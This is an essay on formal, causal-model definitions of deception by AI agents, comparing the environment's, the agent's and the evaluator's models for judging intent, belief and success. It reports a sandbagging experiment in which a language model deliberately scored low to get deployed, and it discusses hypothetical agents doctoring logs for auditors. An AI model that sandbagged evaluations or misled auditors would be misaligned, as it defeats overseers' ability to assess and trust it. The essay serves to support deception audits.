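# Whose causal model decides whether an AI agent deceived: the evaluator's, the agent's or the environment's

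## What is claimed when an AI agent is said to deceive

Under a long-standing philosophical definition, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to believe something false that the deceiver does not believe. AI safety researchers have turned this idea into formal definitions that developers and auditors can use to check whether an AI agent (a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) deceived a person or another program. These definitions rely on causal models, which are sets of variables with equations for how each variable depends on the others. A causal model lets one compute what would have happened if a variable had taken a different value. Whoever applies such a definition has to supply the model, and the three obvious candidates are a correct model of the agent's situation, the agent's own model of it, and the accuser's model of it. When these models disagree, the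 agent can count as having deceived someone under one model but not under another.

The causal models disagree in one case from safety testing. Testers worry about sandbagging, which *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) defines as the deliberate suppression of demonstrated capability on evaluations. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which experimenters told a language model that its goal was to advance human progress through mathematical research. When they added that nobody would deploy it if it got more than half of its answers right, the model scored lower and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

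Now suppose the examiner who reads the low score already has the high one. She knows what the model can do, and watching it answer wrongly doesn't change her mind. According to its written reasoning, the model answered wrongly to look weaker than it is, yet nobody came away with a false belief about its ability. Two people could agree on everything in the transcript and still disagree about whether to count this as deception. Explaining what they disagree about requires some formal tools.

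### Causal models and actual causes

Deceiving is a way of causing, so the formal account starts with causation. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy throws just as accurately, so his rock would have shattered the bottle if hers hadn't.

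Lawyers use the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test fails when there is a backup cause. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, but it does not count as a cause under the test because Billy's throw would have shattered the bottle anyway.

To repair the test one has to write the causal model out. Let ST and BT record whether Suzy and Billy throw (1 for yes, 0 for no), SH and BH whether each one's rock hits the intact bottle, and BS whether the bottle shatters. Factors outside the model settle ST and BT; one full specification of those outside factors is a context. The other variables have equations:

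- SH = 1 exactly when ST = 1
- BH = 1 exactly when BT = 1 and SH = 0
- BS = 1 exactly when SH = 1 or BH = 1

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by removing its equation and leaving the others in place. Setting ST to 0 gives SH = 0, BH = 1 and BS = 1. The bottle still breaks, so the but-for test again fails to identify Suzy's throw as a cause. Halpern's definition fixes this by allowing some variables to be held at their actual values during the intervention. Billy's rock never actually hit an intact bottle, so BH was 0. With BH held at 0, setting ST to 0 makes BS 0, so Suzy's throw is an actual cause of the shattering. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) interprets this as a but-for test conditional on BH = 0. Billy's throw fails the same test because Suzy's rock still hits when BT is set to 0, whichever other variables are held at their actual values.

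The full definition has three conditions. The cause and the effect must both have happened. Some change to the cause, perhaps with other variables held at their actual values, must remove the effect. The cause must also have no unnecessary parts, so dropping a cigarette and sneezing can't together count as the cause of the fire.

All of this is relative to a causal model. Suppose we drop SH and BH and write only that BS = 1 exactly when ST = 1 or BT = 1. That equation is true of the story, but the only thing left to hold fixed is Billy's throw, which did happen. Suzy's throw alone is therefore no longer a cause, and only the two throws together count as one. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) makes the general point that A may be a cause of B in one causal model and not in another. What makes a model apt, meaning fit to support verdicts about causes, is a large and separate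 question. But a claim that S caused something already depends on a choice of model, even before belief or intention is considered.

### Decisions, utilities and policies

To represent agents with aims, *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds two kinds of variable to a causal model, forming a causal game. A decision variable belongs to an agent and has no equation until that agent supplies a policy, which is a rule that gives its decision for each thing it may observe. A utility variable is a number that also belongs to an agent, and each agent looks for the policy that gives its utility variables the highest expected total. Once every agent has a policy, the game becomes an ordinary causal model again, so one can intervene in it and ask about causes. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent would gain by changing only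 its own.

In a game, the effect of an intervention can depend on whether the agents know about it. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, a worker who is either hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university, and an automated hiring system sees the degree but not the temperament. If the worker is forced to go and the hiring system keeps its existing policy, the worker's expected payoff can be as low as −1.5, because that policy may reject graduates. If university places are instead assigned by a lottery that the system can take into account, a degree no longer carries any information about temperament. The system's best policy is then to hire everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 4.25. The tests for belief and intention are closer to the lottery, because they depend on how an agent would choose if it could take the change into account.

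### The three clauses and the test for belief

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, give a definition of deception that one can compute inside a causal game. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T has a false belief about φ;
3. S does not believe φ.

A proposition here is any true-or-false statement about the values of variables. Deception ordinarily concerns T's belief, but the first clause concerns T's decision because Sahbane and colleagues define belief in terms of decisions. For them, an agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed φ to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed φ to be false.

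They illustrate this with a small war game between two players, S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T sees this and then attacks or holds off. T wants to attack only if S is weak. S gets 2 if T holds off, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. In the equilibrium they study, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats, so a weak S bluffs successfully. When S is weak, T holds off, as it would have if it had observed that S was strong. If T had observed that S was weak, it would have attacked. T therefore falsely believes that S is strong.

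T isn't certain of anything, but the test counts its 0.9 chance as belief because T acts on it. The test also can't assign an agent a belief about something that makes no difference to its choice. S defends whether it is strong or weak, so by the letter of the test it believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak, although it has observed which it is. The third clause requires only that S not believe the false proposition, so it holds even though S has no belief either way. (Sahbane and colleagues write at this step that S does not believe it is weak. The clause requires "strong", and the apparent slip doesn't affect their verdict.) Likewise, an examiner who would approve a model at any score has no belief about its ability, and on this definition nobody could deceive her about it.

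### Intention as a comparison of policies

The first clause, which requires intent, matters most. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for intent. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other policy would have made the other policy just as good for the agent. In the paper's example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would no longer want to burn the garage down if he were going to get the money anyway, but he still would if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intended the payout but not the loss of the car.

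For the formal version, let π be the policy that the agent follows and π̂ a reference policy, meaning one that it could have followed instead. Let **Y** be a set of variables, and let **W** list, for each of them, the contexts in which one fixes its value. An agent intentionally causes the outcome of a variable in a given context if there is a **Y** that contains the variable, a **W** that includes the context, and a reference policy such that

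$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum U_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi}\mid \mathbf{W}}\Big]$$

and no smaller choice of **Y** or **W** would do. The left side is the utility that the agent expects from the policy it chose. The right side is what it would expect from the reference policy if the variables in **Y** took, in the contexts in **W**, the values that the chosen policy would have given them. Ward and colleagues call this subjective intention, because they compute both sides in a model of the agent's own beliefs.

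A numerical example shows how the last requirement, minimality, works. Suppose the payout is worth 10 to Bob, the garage is worth 3, and he cares nothing for Alice's car. Burning the garage gives him 7, and the reference policy of leaving it alone gives him 0. If the payout is fixed, leaving the garage alone gives him 10, and since 7 ≤ 10, the inequality holds. If only the destruction of the car is fixed, leaving the garage alone gives him 0, so the inequality fails. If both are fixed, the inequality holds again, but fixing the payout was enough by itself, so minimality excludes the car's destruction.

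The contexts also matter in the war game. The natural reference policy is the honest one, in which S defends if strong and retreats if weak. In the payoffs that follow, T attacks whenever S retreats, except in the last row.

| Policy of S | Utility if strong (0.9) | Utility if weak (0.1) | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest, with T certain to hold off | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

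S does better by bluffing than by being honest, unless T is guaranteed to hold off, in which case S does better by being honest. So S intends to cause T to hold off. By minimality, T's decision needs to be fixed only in the contexts where S is weak, because a strong S defends under either policy. Relative to the honest policy, S therefore intentionally causes T to hold off only when S is weak. Together with T's false belief and the third clause of the definition, this means that a weak S deceives T.

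Whether a system counts as intending an outcome can depend on the reference policy, so whoever chooses the alternatives can affect the verdict. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender system that earns 1 whenever the user watches. The user prefers comedy or drama with equal probability, and will also watch anything addictive. Showing addictive content to everyone earns 1, and so does matching each user's taste. If the addictive policy is compared with the matching policy, the inequality holds with nothing fixed, so minimality leaves **Y** empty and the system intends nothing. If it is compared with showing comedy to everyone, which earns 0.5, the inequality holds only if the drama lovers are guaranteed to watch, so their watching counts as intended.

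Ward and colleagues also prove a link back to the bottle. If an agent intentionally causes an outcome in their sense, then its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's subjective causal model. (They have a second, behavioural test of intention as well, which looks at whether the agent changes its policy once the outcome is guaranteed.)

Not every definition of deception requires intention. *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception by its causal effects, as signals that systematically produce false beliefs and thereby move the receiver's actions in the signaler's favour. This lets researchers look for deception empirically without first settling whether a language model has mental states, but it blurs a distinction that people who investigate AI systems tend to care about. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of a language model that repeats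 a popular misconception because its training made the false continuation likely. That is causally different from a policy that favours the false statement because it will mislead. When the deceptive objective comes from a human, it remains the human's unless the model itself selects the misleading behaviour for its expected effect. This matters for sandbagging tests in which the prompt orders wrong answers. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) keeps an intention test much like the one above so that accidental misleading falls outside the definition.

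Dropping intention from the definition wouldn't remove the need to choose a causal model. One condition in *AI Deception* compares the receiver's belief with the signaler's, and allows the receiver's belief to be true. So somebody still has to establish what the signaler believes, which is hard when the signaler is a language model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes language models' beliefs as unstable and far more dependent on context than those of humans or animals.

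### Three models, and a definition that names none of them

The environment's model is a causal model that correctly describes the agent's actual situation. The agent's model is the one the agent acts on, whether or not it is correct. The evaluator's model is the one a person uses when attributing deception to the agent, and it includes what that person believes about the agent's model.

The three clauses don't specify whose model should be used to decide what S intended, what T believed, or whether φ was false. Sahbane and colleagues also wrote a program that checks for deception, and it takes a single causal game as input. For each context, the program uses that game to compute whether S intends to cause T's decision, whether S and T believe φ, and whether φ is true. Using one game was reasonable for their purposes because they had built the games themselves, so the input was both correct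 about the environment and the evaluators' own model, and S had learned its policy by playing that same game. They call the check sound and complete because it goes through every context, and this is true for the game it is given. The underlying framework makes the same simplification. Hammond and colleagues assume that all the agents know the parameters of the game, note that this amounts to a common prior (a shared starting set of probabilities), and don't relax the assumption because doing so would add complexity.

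Outside such toy settings the models differ, and the result of the intention test can depend on which one is used. Ward and colleagues use an old philosophical example about Louis, who wants to kill his uncle. While driving to the uncle's house to do it, Louis gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In the environment's model, the pedestrian and the uncle are one variable, which lies on the path from Louis's driving to something he wants, so under the inequality he may well count as having intended the death. In Louis's own model, the pedestrian and the uncle are two people, and running over the pedestrian does nothing for him, so he did not intend it. Ward and colleagues take the second answer to be right, as most people would.

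The disagreement over the examiner with the high score in her drawer comes from applying the definition to different causal models. Let φ be the proposition that the agent is weak at mathematics. In the environment's model, the examiner has seen the earlier result, so the wrong answers don't change her belief about the agent's ability. That belief is true, so the second clause fails and there was no deception. In the agent's model, if its written reasoning is a fair guide, the examiner learns about its ability only from the answers in front of her, so wrong answers lead her to think it weak and to deploy it. All three clauses hold in that model. The act was therefore an attempted deception, because the agent's own model shows it was meant to create a false belief, but it didn't create one.

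The result of using the evaluator's model depends on who the evaluator is. The examiner knows what she believed, so her model matches the environment's on that point. An outside auditor who has only the second transcript and doesn't know about the first score will assume the examiner was fooled and wrongly record a successful deception.

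## Assigning each part of the definition to a model

The definition from Sahbane and colleagues has three clauses, but applying it means answering four questions: whether S's act caused T's decision, whether S intended that effect, whether T ended up with a false belief, and whether S believed the proposition. The first clause, that S intentionally causes T's decision, combines the first two questions. They need separate answers because S can intend an effect that its act never had.

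### What happened to T

Ward and colleagues proved that an agent's decision causes every outcome the agent intends, but the proof covers only causation in the agent's own model. In the world, the decision may have had no effect, as an adaptation of their spy example shows. A spy who knows where a minefield lies signals to enemy submarines to lead them into it. Sometimes the signal doesn't arrive and a submarine picks a direction at random. If it happens to pick the minefield, the spy did not intentionally cause that, because the submarine would have gone there whatever the spy had sent.

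That spy's model allows for lost signals. If the spy's model instead assumed that every signal arrives, it would imply that the signal caused the submarine to turn towards the mines, although the submarine never received it. Studying only the spy would not reveal that the signal was lost. Whether S moved T must therefore be determined with the environment's model.

Philosophers also restrict how S may change T's belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the example of Andrew getting Ben to believe that there are vampires in England. Andrew deceives Ben if he writes a book that claims to prove it and Ben believes the book, but not if he causes the belief by operating on Ben's brain. On this view, S has to bring about evidence from which T forms the belief. An AI agent that writes a false entry into another program's memory has therefore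 tampered with the program without deceiving it.

The evidence must also contribute to the false belief. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, describes an estate agent who dresses like an expert. The customer takes him for one, but only because a friend said so, and so the estate agent has not deceived him. The estate agent may well think that his clothes convinced the customer.

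The environment's model also determines whether φ is false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe, persuades Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Some philosophers count this as deception and weaken the definition so that the deceiver need not think the proposition false, as long as he doesn't think it true. The third clause from Sahbane and colleagues has the same weak form. But Michael's own model leaves open whether the bridge is safe, so whether Gertrude's belief is false depends on the actual state of the bridge.

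T's beliefs are facts about T, so a correct model of the environment has to describe them as they are, even when they are mistaken. The belief test is based on T's choices, which depend on how T understands the situation. S may be wrong about what T believes, but that doesn't change what T believes.

### What S was trying to do

The choice of model is less obvious for intention, because the formal test works equally well on either one. Ward and colleagues state the test in a causal influence model, which in their paper amounts to a causal game with one agent making one decision. Such a model can represent the world either as the agent believes it to be or as it is. They use the agent's model for intention because people usually take intentions to depend on an agent's other internal states, such as its beliefs and desires. They find a model of the actual world more useful for inferring intentions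 from the agent's behavior.

Some invented numbers show what the test does with Louis, who didn't know that the pedestrian he ran over was his uncle. Say that the uncle's death is worth 100 to Louis, that running anybody over costs him 20, and that keeping control of the car is worth 0. (This leaves out whatever would have happened at the uncle's house.)

In the environment's model, the pedestrian is Louis's uncle, and running him over is worth 80. If the uncle's death were guaranteed, keeping control would be worth 100, so the death passes the test for an intended outcome. In Louis's own model, the pedestrian is a stranger, and running him over is worth −20. Keeping control is better even with no outcome guaranteed, so by minimality Louis intended none. The environment's model gives the wrong answer because it includes a fact that Louis didn't know.

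Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, build the agent's view into the definition from the start. They define intention relative to an epistemic state, which has three parts:

- a set of causal settings that the agent considers possible, each of them a causal model together with a context
- a probability for each setting
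- a utility for each complete way that things could turn out

An action counts as intended if the agent performed it, had at least one alternative, and expected no higher utility from any alternative, given its own probabilities. To test whether the agent intended an outcome, we suppose that the outcome is guaranteed and compare the agent's actions. Ward and colleagues later built on this method.

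With probabilities in the definition, Louis can be unsure who the pedestrian is. If he gives a chance p to its being his uncle, running the man over is worth 100p − 20 to him, so the action counts as intended only if p is at least 0.2. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that Louis thought it extremely unlikely, so he would have preferred not to run the man over and did not intend to. If Louis had put the chance at one in four and driven on, he would have expected to gain 5, and by the same test he would have run his uncle over intentionally. Likewise, an AI agent that merely suspects its answer will mislead someone may or may not count as intending to mislead, depending on how strongly it suspects this and what it stands to gain.

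What an agent intended depends on which variables its model contains, as well as on its probabilities and utilities. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a version of the trolley problem. Someone diverts a runaway trolley heading for five people onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before it reaches the five. If the model has one variable for the trolley hitting the man and another for his death, the person intended the hit, which stops the trolley, but not the death. If the model has only a variable for the death, and the death is what stops the trolley, the person intended the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider the model without a separate variable for the hit appropriate for someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

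The same difficulty arises with the language model that answered mathematics questions badly to get itself deployed. If it thought deployment depended directly on its score, with the examiner's opinion as a by-product, it intended the low score and the deployment but not the false belief, just as the person at the lever did not intend the death. If it thought deployment depended on what the examiner believed about its ability, it intended the false belief as well. The first clause from Sahbane and colleagues holds in both cases because it refers only to T's decision. A definition that required S to intend the false belief itself would give different verdicts in the two cases.

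Two people can also agree on the agent's model and still disagree about what the agent intends, because they define intention differently. In a variant of Ward and colleagues' recommender example, the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. This earns the system more than any other outcome, but the system can't influence whether it happens. Ward and colleagues object that, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the system intends the user to "watch" only when the user is asleep, because that is the best outcome it considers possible. Under Ward and colleagues' own definition, an agent can intend only what it believes it can affect. This definition seems better for judging deception, because an agent that hopes the examiner will overlook an error, but thinks it can do nothing to bring that about, hasn't set out to deceive anyone.

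Whether S believed φ is also a question for the agent's model. If George mistakenly believes that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction and tells Hillary so, he isn't lying, but philosophers disagree about whether he deceives her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some say a person can deceive by mistake, while many others hold that deceiving is always intentional and call the unintentional cases "misleading". Under the three-clause definition, George misleads Hillary unwittingly, because he believes what he tells her. An accuser who inferred George's belief from a causal game in which he observes the true state of the enemy's arsenal would wrongly conclude that he knew his claim was false. The accuser would make the same mistake about any agent that misread, forgot or never received the information it observes in the game.

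### Whether deceiving requires success

In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", Pablo Ibbieta is a prisoner awaiting execution. His guards want to know where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks that Gris is with his cousins, so he tells the guards that Gris is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, and they arrest him and release Ibbieta.

In Ibbieta's own model, every clause of the definition holds. In the environment's model, the guards' belief is true, so the second clause fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the verdict that follows from the environment's model, which is that Ibbieta lied but did not deceive the guards about where Gris was. A lie doesn't have to be believed, but philosophers call "deceive" a success verb because it applies only once a particular result has come about, in this case a false belief.

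An attempt can miss that result because the hearer doesn't believe the speaker or because the statement turns out to be true. Heidenreich's estate agent lies about the quality of a parquet floor to a customer who is a skilled carpenter, and the carpenter can see the floor's quality for himself and doesn't believe the lie. The guards did act on what Ibbieta told them, but it was true. Logicians' formal definitions of deception often cover the first kind of failure and leave out the second. The table takes the traditional philosophical definition and three others that Heidenreich reviews, and sorts their conditions by whether they concern the speaker's mind or the world. In it, p is the proposition the speaker wants the hearer to believe.

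| Definition | Conditions on the speaker's mind | Conditions on the world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traditional | Intends the hearer to believe p; knows or believes that p is false | The hearer comes to believe p because of the speaker; p is false |
| O'Neill (2003) | Intends the hearer to believe p; believes that p is false | The hearer believes p |
| Meggle (2000) | As in O'Neill; also believes that the message will produce the belief | The speaker sends the message; the message produces the belief |
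| Sakama and colleagues (2010) | As in O'Neill; also believes the message and expects the hearer to infer p from it | The speaker sends the message |

Neither O'Neill nor Meggle requires p to be false in fact. By O'Neill's definition, Ibbieta deceived his guards, because he wanted them to believe that Gris was in the cemetery, he thought it false, and they believed it. Heidenreich faults all three definitions for other reasons but doesn't object to this omission. The omission seems a defect, at least for anyone who wants "deceived" to apply only to people who end up with a false belief.

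We can keep the intuition that Ibbieta deceived the guards if we consider a different proposition, that he believed what he said. He knew this was false, and the guards presumably thought it was true, since they would hardly have acted on his word if they had seen that he was making it up. The deception about that proposition succeeded in the environment's model as well. An accuser reporting a failed deception should therefore check whether the agent also misled someone about its own beliefs or efforts, because that deception may have succeeded.

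Some definitions include failed attempts. The psychologist Aldert Vrij, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, defines lying as a deliberate attempt, "successful or unsuccessful", to create a belief that the communicator considers untrue. This equates lying with trying to deceive, but leaves open whether a failed attempt is deception. Two of the four definitions of deception in a 1998 paper by Firozabadi and colleagues do count failed attempts, because they use an operator that means "attempts to bring about". Heidenreich, who reviews the paper, rejects both definitions because they don't require success.

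The 1998 paper's purpose partly explains the choice. Firozabadi and colleagues wanted to verify that trade procedures exclude fraud, so they needed to know about a forged invoice even if a clerk happened to catch it. The same applies to people who test AI systems before release, because an agent that tried to fool an unusually well-informed examiner will meet others who may know less. Seana Shiffrin, writing about lying, finds it very odd that the verdict should depend on how persuasive the speaker is or how credulous the listener is. Those who count attempts can say the same about deceiving, since meeting a carpenter did not make the estate agent's behaviour any better.

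This is a good argument for recording attempts, but it doesn't show that a failed attempt is a deception. Calling it an attempted deception records both the attempt and the fact that nobody was fooled. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent can intend an outcome that never happens, so long as it considered the outcome possible, so an attempt can be recorded even when it fails. They also cite experiments in which Fiery Cushman found that people judge how wrong an act was largely by the agent's state of mind, but also consider what happened when they decide whether to punish. An accuser who reports only the agent's state of mind or only the outcome leaves out something that the people who receive the report will want to know.

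### Four rules for choosing the model

Someone who regularly has to make attributions needs a rule, set in advance, for which model to use for each question. The simplest rule uses the environment's model for everything, as the deception check programmed by Sahbane and colleagues does. Its great advantage is that outsiders can check the result by examining the bridge, the score sheet and the examiner's records, without having to establish what the agent was thinking. The rule should also rarely give the wrong answer about intention when the agent understands its situation well, because the agent's model will mostly match the environment's.

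Louis remains an objection to the rule, which also errs in the agent's favour. Suppose that deployment is worth 1 to the sandbagging model, and that the examiner, who already has the high score, will refuse to deploy it whatever it answers. In the environment's model, right and wrong answers both earn 0, so wrong answers serve no purpose and the intention test finds that the agent intended nothing by giving them. The rule therefore misses the failed attempt to deceive, and does so exactly when the agent was most mistaken about its chances. A complete model of the environment would include the agent's model of it, since the agent is part of the environment. A defender could use this to answer the objection, but would then be computing intention from the agent's model and everything else from the environment's, which is the mixed rule described below.

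Sakama and colleagues come close to using the agent's model for everything. Apart from the sending of the message, every condition in their formula concerns what the speaker believes or intends. Heidenreich says that they were trying to take the speaker's point of view. Using the agent's model suits the choice of actions, because an agent deciding whether an answer would be deceptive can consult only its own model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect autonomous agents that apply their definitions to focus on judgments they can make before acting. The rule also treats two agents alike if they did the same thing for the same reason, even if only one of them was lucky.

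The trouble is that T drops out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions in passing that a person could mistake a waxed dummy for another person and lie to it. By the agent's model alone, the person could also deceive the dummy. The question of whether φ is false also loses most of its point, because φ is false in S's model more or less whenever S believes it to be false, and in Michael's case, where S has no opinion about the bridge, the rule gives no answer at all. Nor could a developer use such a rule to count how many users an AI system had deceived, since the count would come from the system's beliefs about its users. (An agent whose picture was carelessly or conveniently wrong would also get off lightly, though what it ought to have believed is a separate question.)

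One might object to both rules that nobody has access to the environment's model or the agent's model. Evaluators have only their own beliefs about the world and the agent, and they base every verdict on those. This is the best argument for using the evaluator's model for every part of the definition. Evaluators already work this way, and an evaluator who has to write the model down gives others something specific to dispute.

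In an experiment by Ward and colleagues, the judgement about intention depends on the evaluator's causal model. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, when asked, but refused when the request added that the user already knew how to make C-4. Because guaranteeing the outcome changed what GPT-4 did, Ward and colleagues' behavioural test counts it as having intended the user to learn how to make C-4. They consider two explanations, and the transcripts fit both. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the added sentence named it, in which case it resembles Louis and did not intend the result. Or it may have known all along that the text described making C-4, and the explicit mention led it to give more weight to being harmless, in which case the result may have been intentional. Ward and colleagues conclude that assessing intention requires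 the observers' causal model to correspond to the agent's.

That requirement counts against using the evaluator's model as the standard. If a model's verdicts can be trusted only when the model corresponds to something else, then that other thing makes the verdicts right. An old joke in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this. On a train, Pavel tells Trofim that he is going to Pinsk. Trofim knows this is true but calls Pavel a liar, because he thinks Pavel said it to make him believe he was going to Minsk. The accusation depends entirely on Trofim's picture of what Pavel expects him to believe, and Trofim never considers whether that picture is right. Pavel may simply have been telling him where he was going. If the evaluator's model were the standard, Trofim's charge would be correct because Trofim believes it, and another passenger who thought Pavel honest would be correct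 too. Evaluators need their own models, but they should treat them as estimates of the agent's model and the environment's, and correct them when they turn out to be wrong.

The mixed rule uses the agent's model for intention and disbelief, and the environment's model for causation and falsity. The traditional definition already makes this split, since it requires the belief to be false and the deceiver to know or believe that it is false. Meggle's formula also includes the link between the message and the hearer's belief twice, once as something the speaker believes and once as a fact. The rule fits Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account of moral responsibility, in which causation depends on what happened and blameworthiness on beliefs held before the act. It also classifies the earlier cases as most people would. The sandbagging model and Ibbieta attempted to deceive, the carpenter escaped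 a deception, and George misled Hillary unwittingly.

Someone who checks each clause of the mixed rule separately can find them all satisfied when no deception took place. Suppose an agent plans to send an auditor a doctored log tomorrow. Today it accidentally attaches the wrong file to a message, and the file leads the auditor to believe exactly what the doctored log was meant to make her believe. The agent intends her to believe it, the agent's act caused her to believe it, the belief is false, and the agent doesn't believe it. Yet the agent did not deceive her today, just as Louis did not murder his uncle when he accidentally ran him over. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid counting Louis's act as murder by first asking whether he intended the act of running the man over. The mixed rule should likewise require that the agent chose the act in order to cause the false belief.

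The two models also have to describe the same things. Louis's model has two people where the environment's has one, so we can't say whether he intended "this death" until we specify which of his variables it refers to. With an AI agent the gap may be wider. The proposition might be that the agent is weak at mathematics, while the agent's model contains only a score and a threshold, and nothing corresponding to mathematical ability. The third clause then holds by default, because an agent can't believe a proposition that its model can't express. The case for deception would then depend almost entirely on the intention clause, and the accuser would have to show that the agent aimed at some outcome in its own model that amounts to the examiner's false belief.

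## Testing whether a model is apt for the world, the evaluator or the agent

The mixed rule uses the agent's model for some parts of the definition of deception and the environment's model for others. Whoever applies the rule still has to write down both models, and a badly written model can give a wrong verdict even on the question it is meant for. Philosophers and computer scientists who study actual causation have proposed tests of aptness, but they meant them for models of the world. An agent's model needs different tests, because it can be wrong about the world and still be exactly what the agent acted on.

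### Five tests of aptness

McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* surveys the proposed tests for aptness. She points out that a causal model is only mathematics until someone specifies what its variables stand for, and that even then it is apt only for a particular situation and purpose.

An example in Hitchcock's *The Intransitivity of Causation* (2001) illustrates several tests. A terrorist means to press a detonator at noon with his right hand. A dog bites that hand shortly before, so he presses with his left, and the bomb explodes. The bite did not cause the explosion. Hitchcock's model has variables for the bite, the explosion and the push, and the push has three values (no push, right hand, left hand). Removing the bite changes which hand he uses, but the bomb still explodes, which is the right result.

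Suppose each hand now has its own variable, so that the bite prevents the right-hand push and separately produces the left-hand push. If we hold fixed that the right-hand push didn't happen and remove the bite, the model has no push and no explosion, so the bite counts as a cause. But this relies on a counterfactual that is false, or at best indeterminate. A terrorist who wasn't using his right hand would presumably have used his left, whether or not a dog had bitten him. An apt model must imply no false counterfactuals. McDonald calls this accuracy and reports that everyone who analyses causation with such models requires it. The modeller is free to choose the variables, but Halpern and Hitchcock say in *Actual causation and the art of modeling* that the world then determines which equations are correct.

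Making the left-hand push depend on the right-hand push would avoid the false counterfactual, but Hitchcock rejects this because both variables describe what the terrorist did at noon, and one can't cause the other. Variables have to be distinct. For the same reason, Halpern and Hitchcock would not allow separate variables for Martha saying hello and Martha saying hello loudly, since she can't do the second without the first. The values of a single variable, however, must exclude one another and cover all the possibilities. If the only values of a variable in the bottle story are that Suzy's rock hit or that Billy's rock hit, it leaves out the cases where both hit and where neither did, and Suzy's throw no longer counts as a cause.

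Hitchcock also requires that a model leave out possibilities that people consider too remote. Suppose the dog could have mauled the terrorist so badly that he couldn't press anything. If the model includes that option, the bite becomes a cause of the explosion, because a mauling would have prevented it. Hitchcock asks his readers whether they had thought of a mauling before he mentioned it. McDonald calls this requirement controversial, because if people's interests determine which possibilities are serious, then what caused what depends partly on people.

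A model also needs enough variables to show the structure of what happened. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude from the case of Suzy and Billy that, to argue that one thing rather than another was the cause, one needs a variable whose value would differ between the two accounts. For example, a lawyer who argues that A's shot, not B's, killed the victim points to the side on which the bullet entered. McDonald proposes a stricter rule, that an apt model must include every variable that lies between two others without replacing the direct link between them. Whether Billy's rock hits is one of these variables, because Suzy's throw affects it and also affects the bottle separately.

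### When added variables keep changing the verdict

The remaining test is stability: adding variables should not change the verdict. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine a series of ever more detailed models of the same case. If the verdict alternates along the series, a lawyer can fairly object to an opponent who relies on, say, the seventh model. If the verdict stops changing after a certain model, that is a strong reason to accept that model.

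Whether one event counts as a cause of another may keep changing as variables are added to a model. In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2018) constructed an infinite series of models in which the answer alternates from each model to the next, even though each keeps all the relations among the variables of the one before. For example, suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in his employer's coffee, nobody has poisoned it, and the employer lives. In a model with no poisoner, the antidote makes no difference. If the model includes an assassin who could have poisoned the coffee but held back, the antidote becomes a cause of survival, because the employer would have needed it had the assassin acted. If it also includes a variable for whether the antidote actually neutralised any poison, the antidote stops being a cause. Adding a second assassin makes it a cause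 again, and the series continues in this way.

Halpern's proof uses the 2005 version of the definition, which allows setting other variables to values they did not have, such as an assassin who acts. The 2015 version, used earlier for Suzy and Billy, holds them at their actual values. Under the 2015 version, adding the assassin to the model does not make the antidote a cause by itself. But the antidote and the assassin's restraint together count as a cause, because changing both would have killed the employer. So adding the assassin still makes the antidote part of a cause, when before it was irrelevant.

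An accuser can also make an agent's message part of a cause by adding a variable to the causal model. Say an auditor would have signed off without the message, because a file on her desk had already convinced her. If the accuser adds a variable for whether that file was on her desk, the message becomes part of a cause, because she would not have signed if both the file and the message had been missing.

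Halpern's remedy is to rank worlds by how normal they are, where a world is a complete assignment of values to the model's variables. One may then appeal only to alternatives at least as normal as what actually happened. Worlds with poisoned coffee are less normal than the actual one, so they can't be used to show that the antidote mattered. Halpern then assumes that it is always abnormal for an added variable to depart from the value its equation gives it. Under that assumption, adding variables can stop a single event from counting as a cause, but can't turn a non-cause into a cause. A combination of events can become a cause and then stop being one, but its status can't change again after that.

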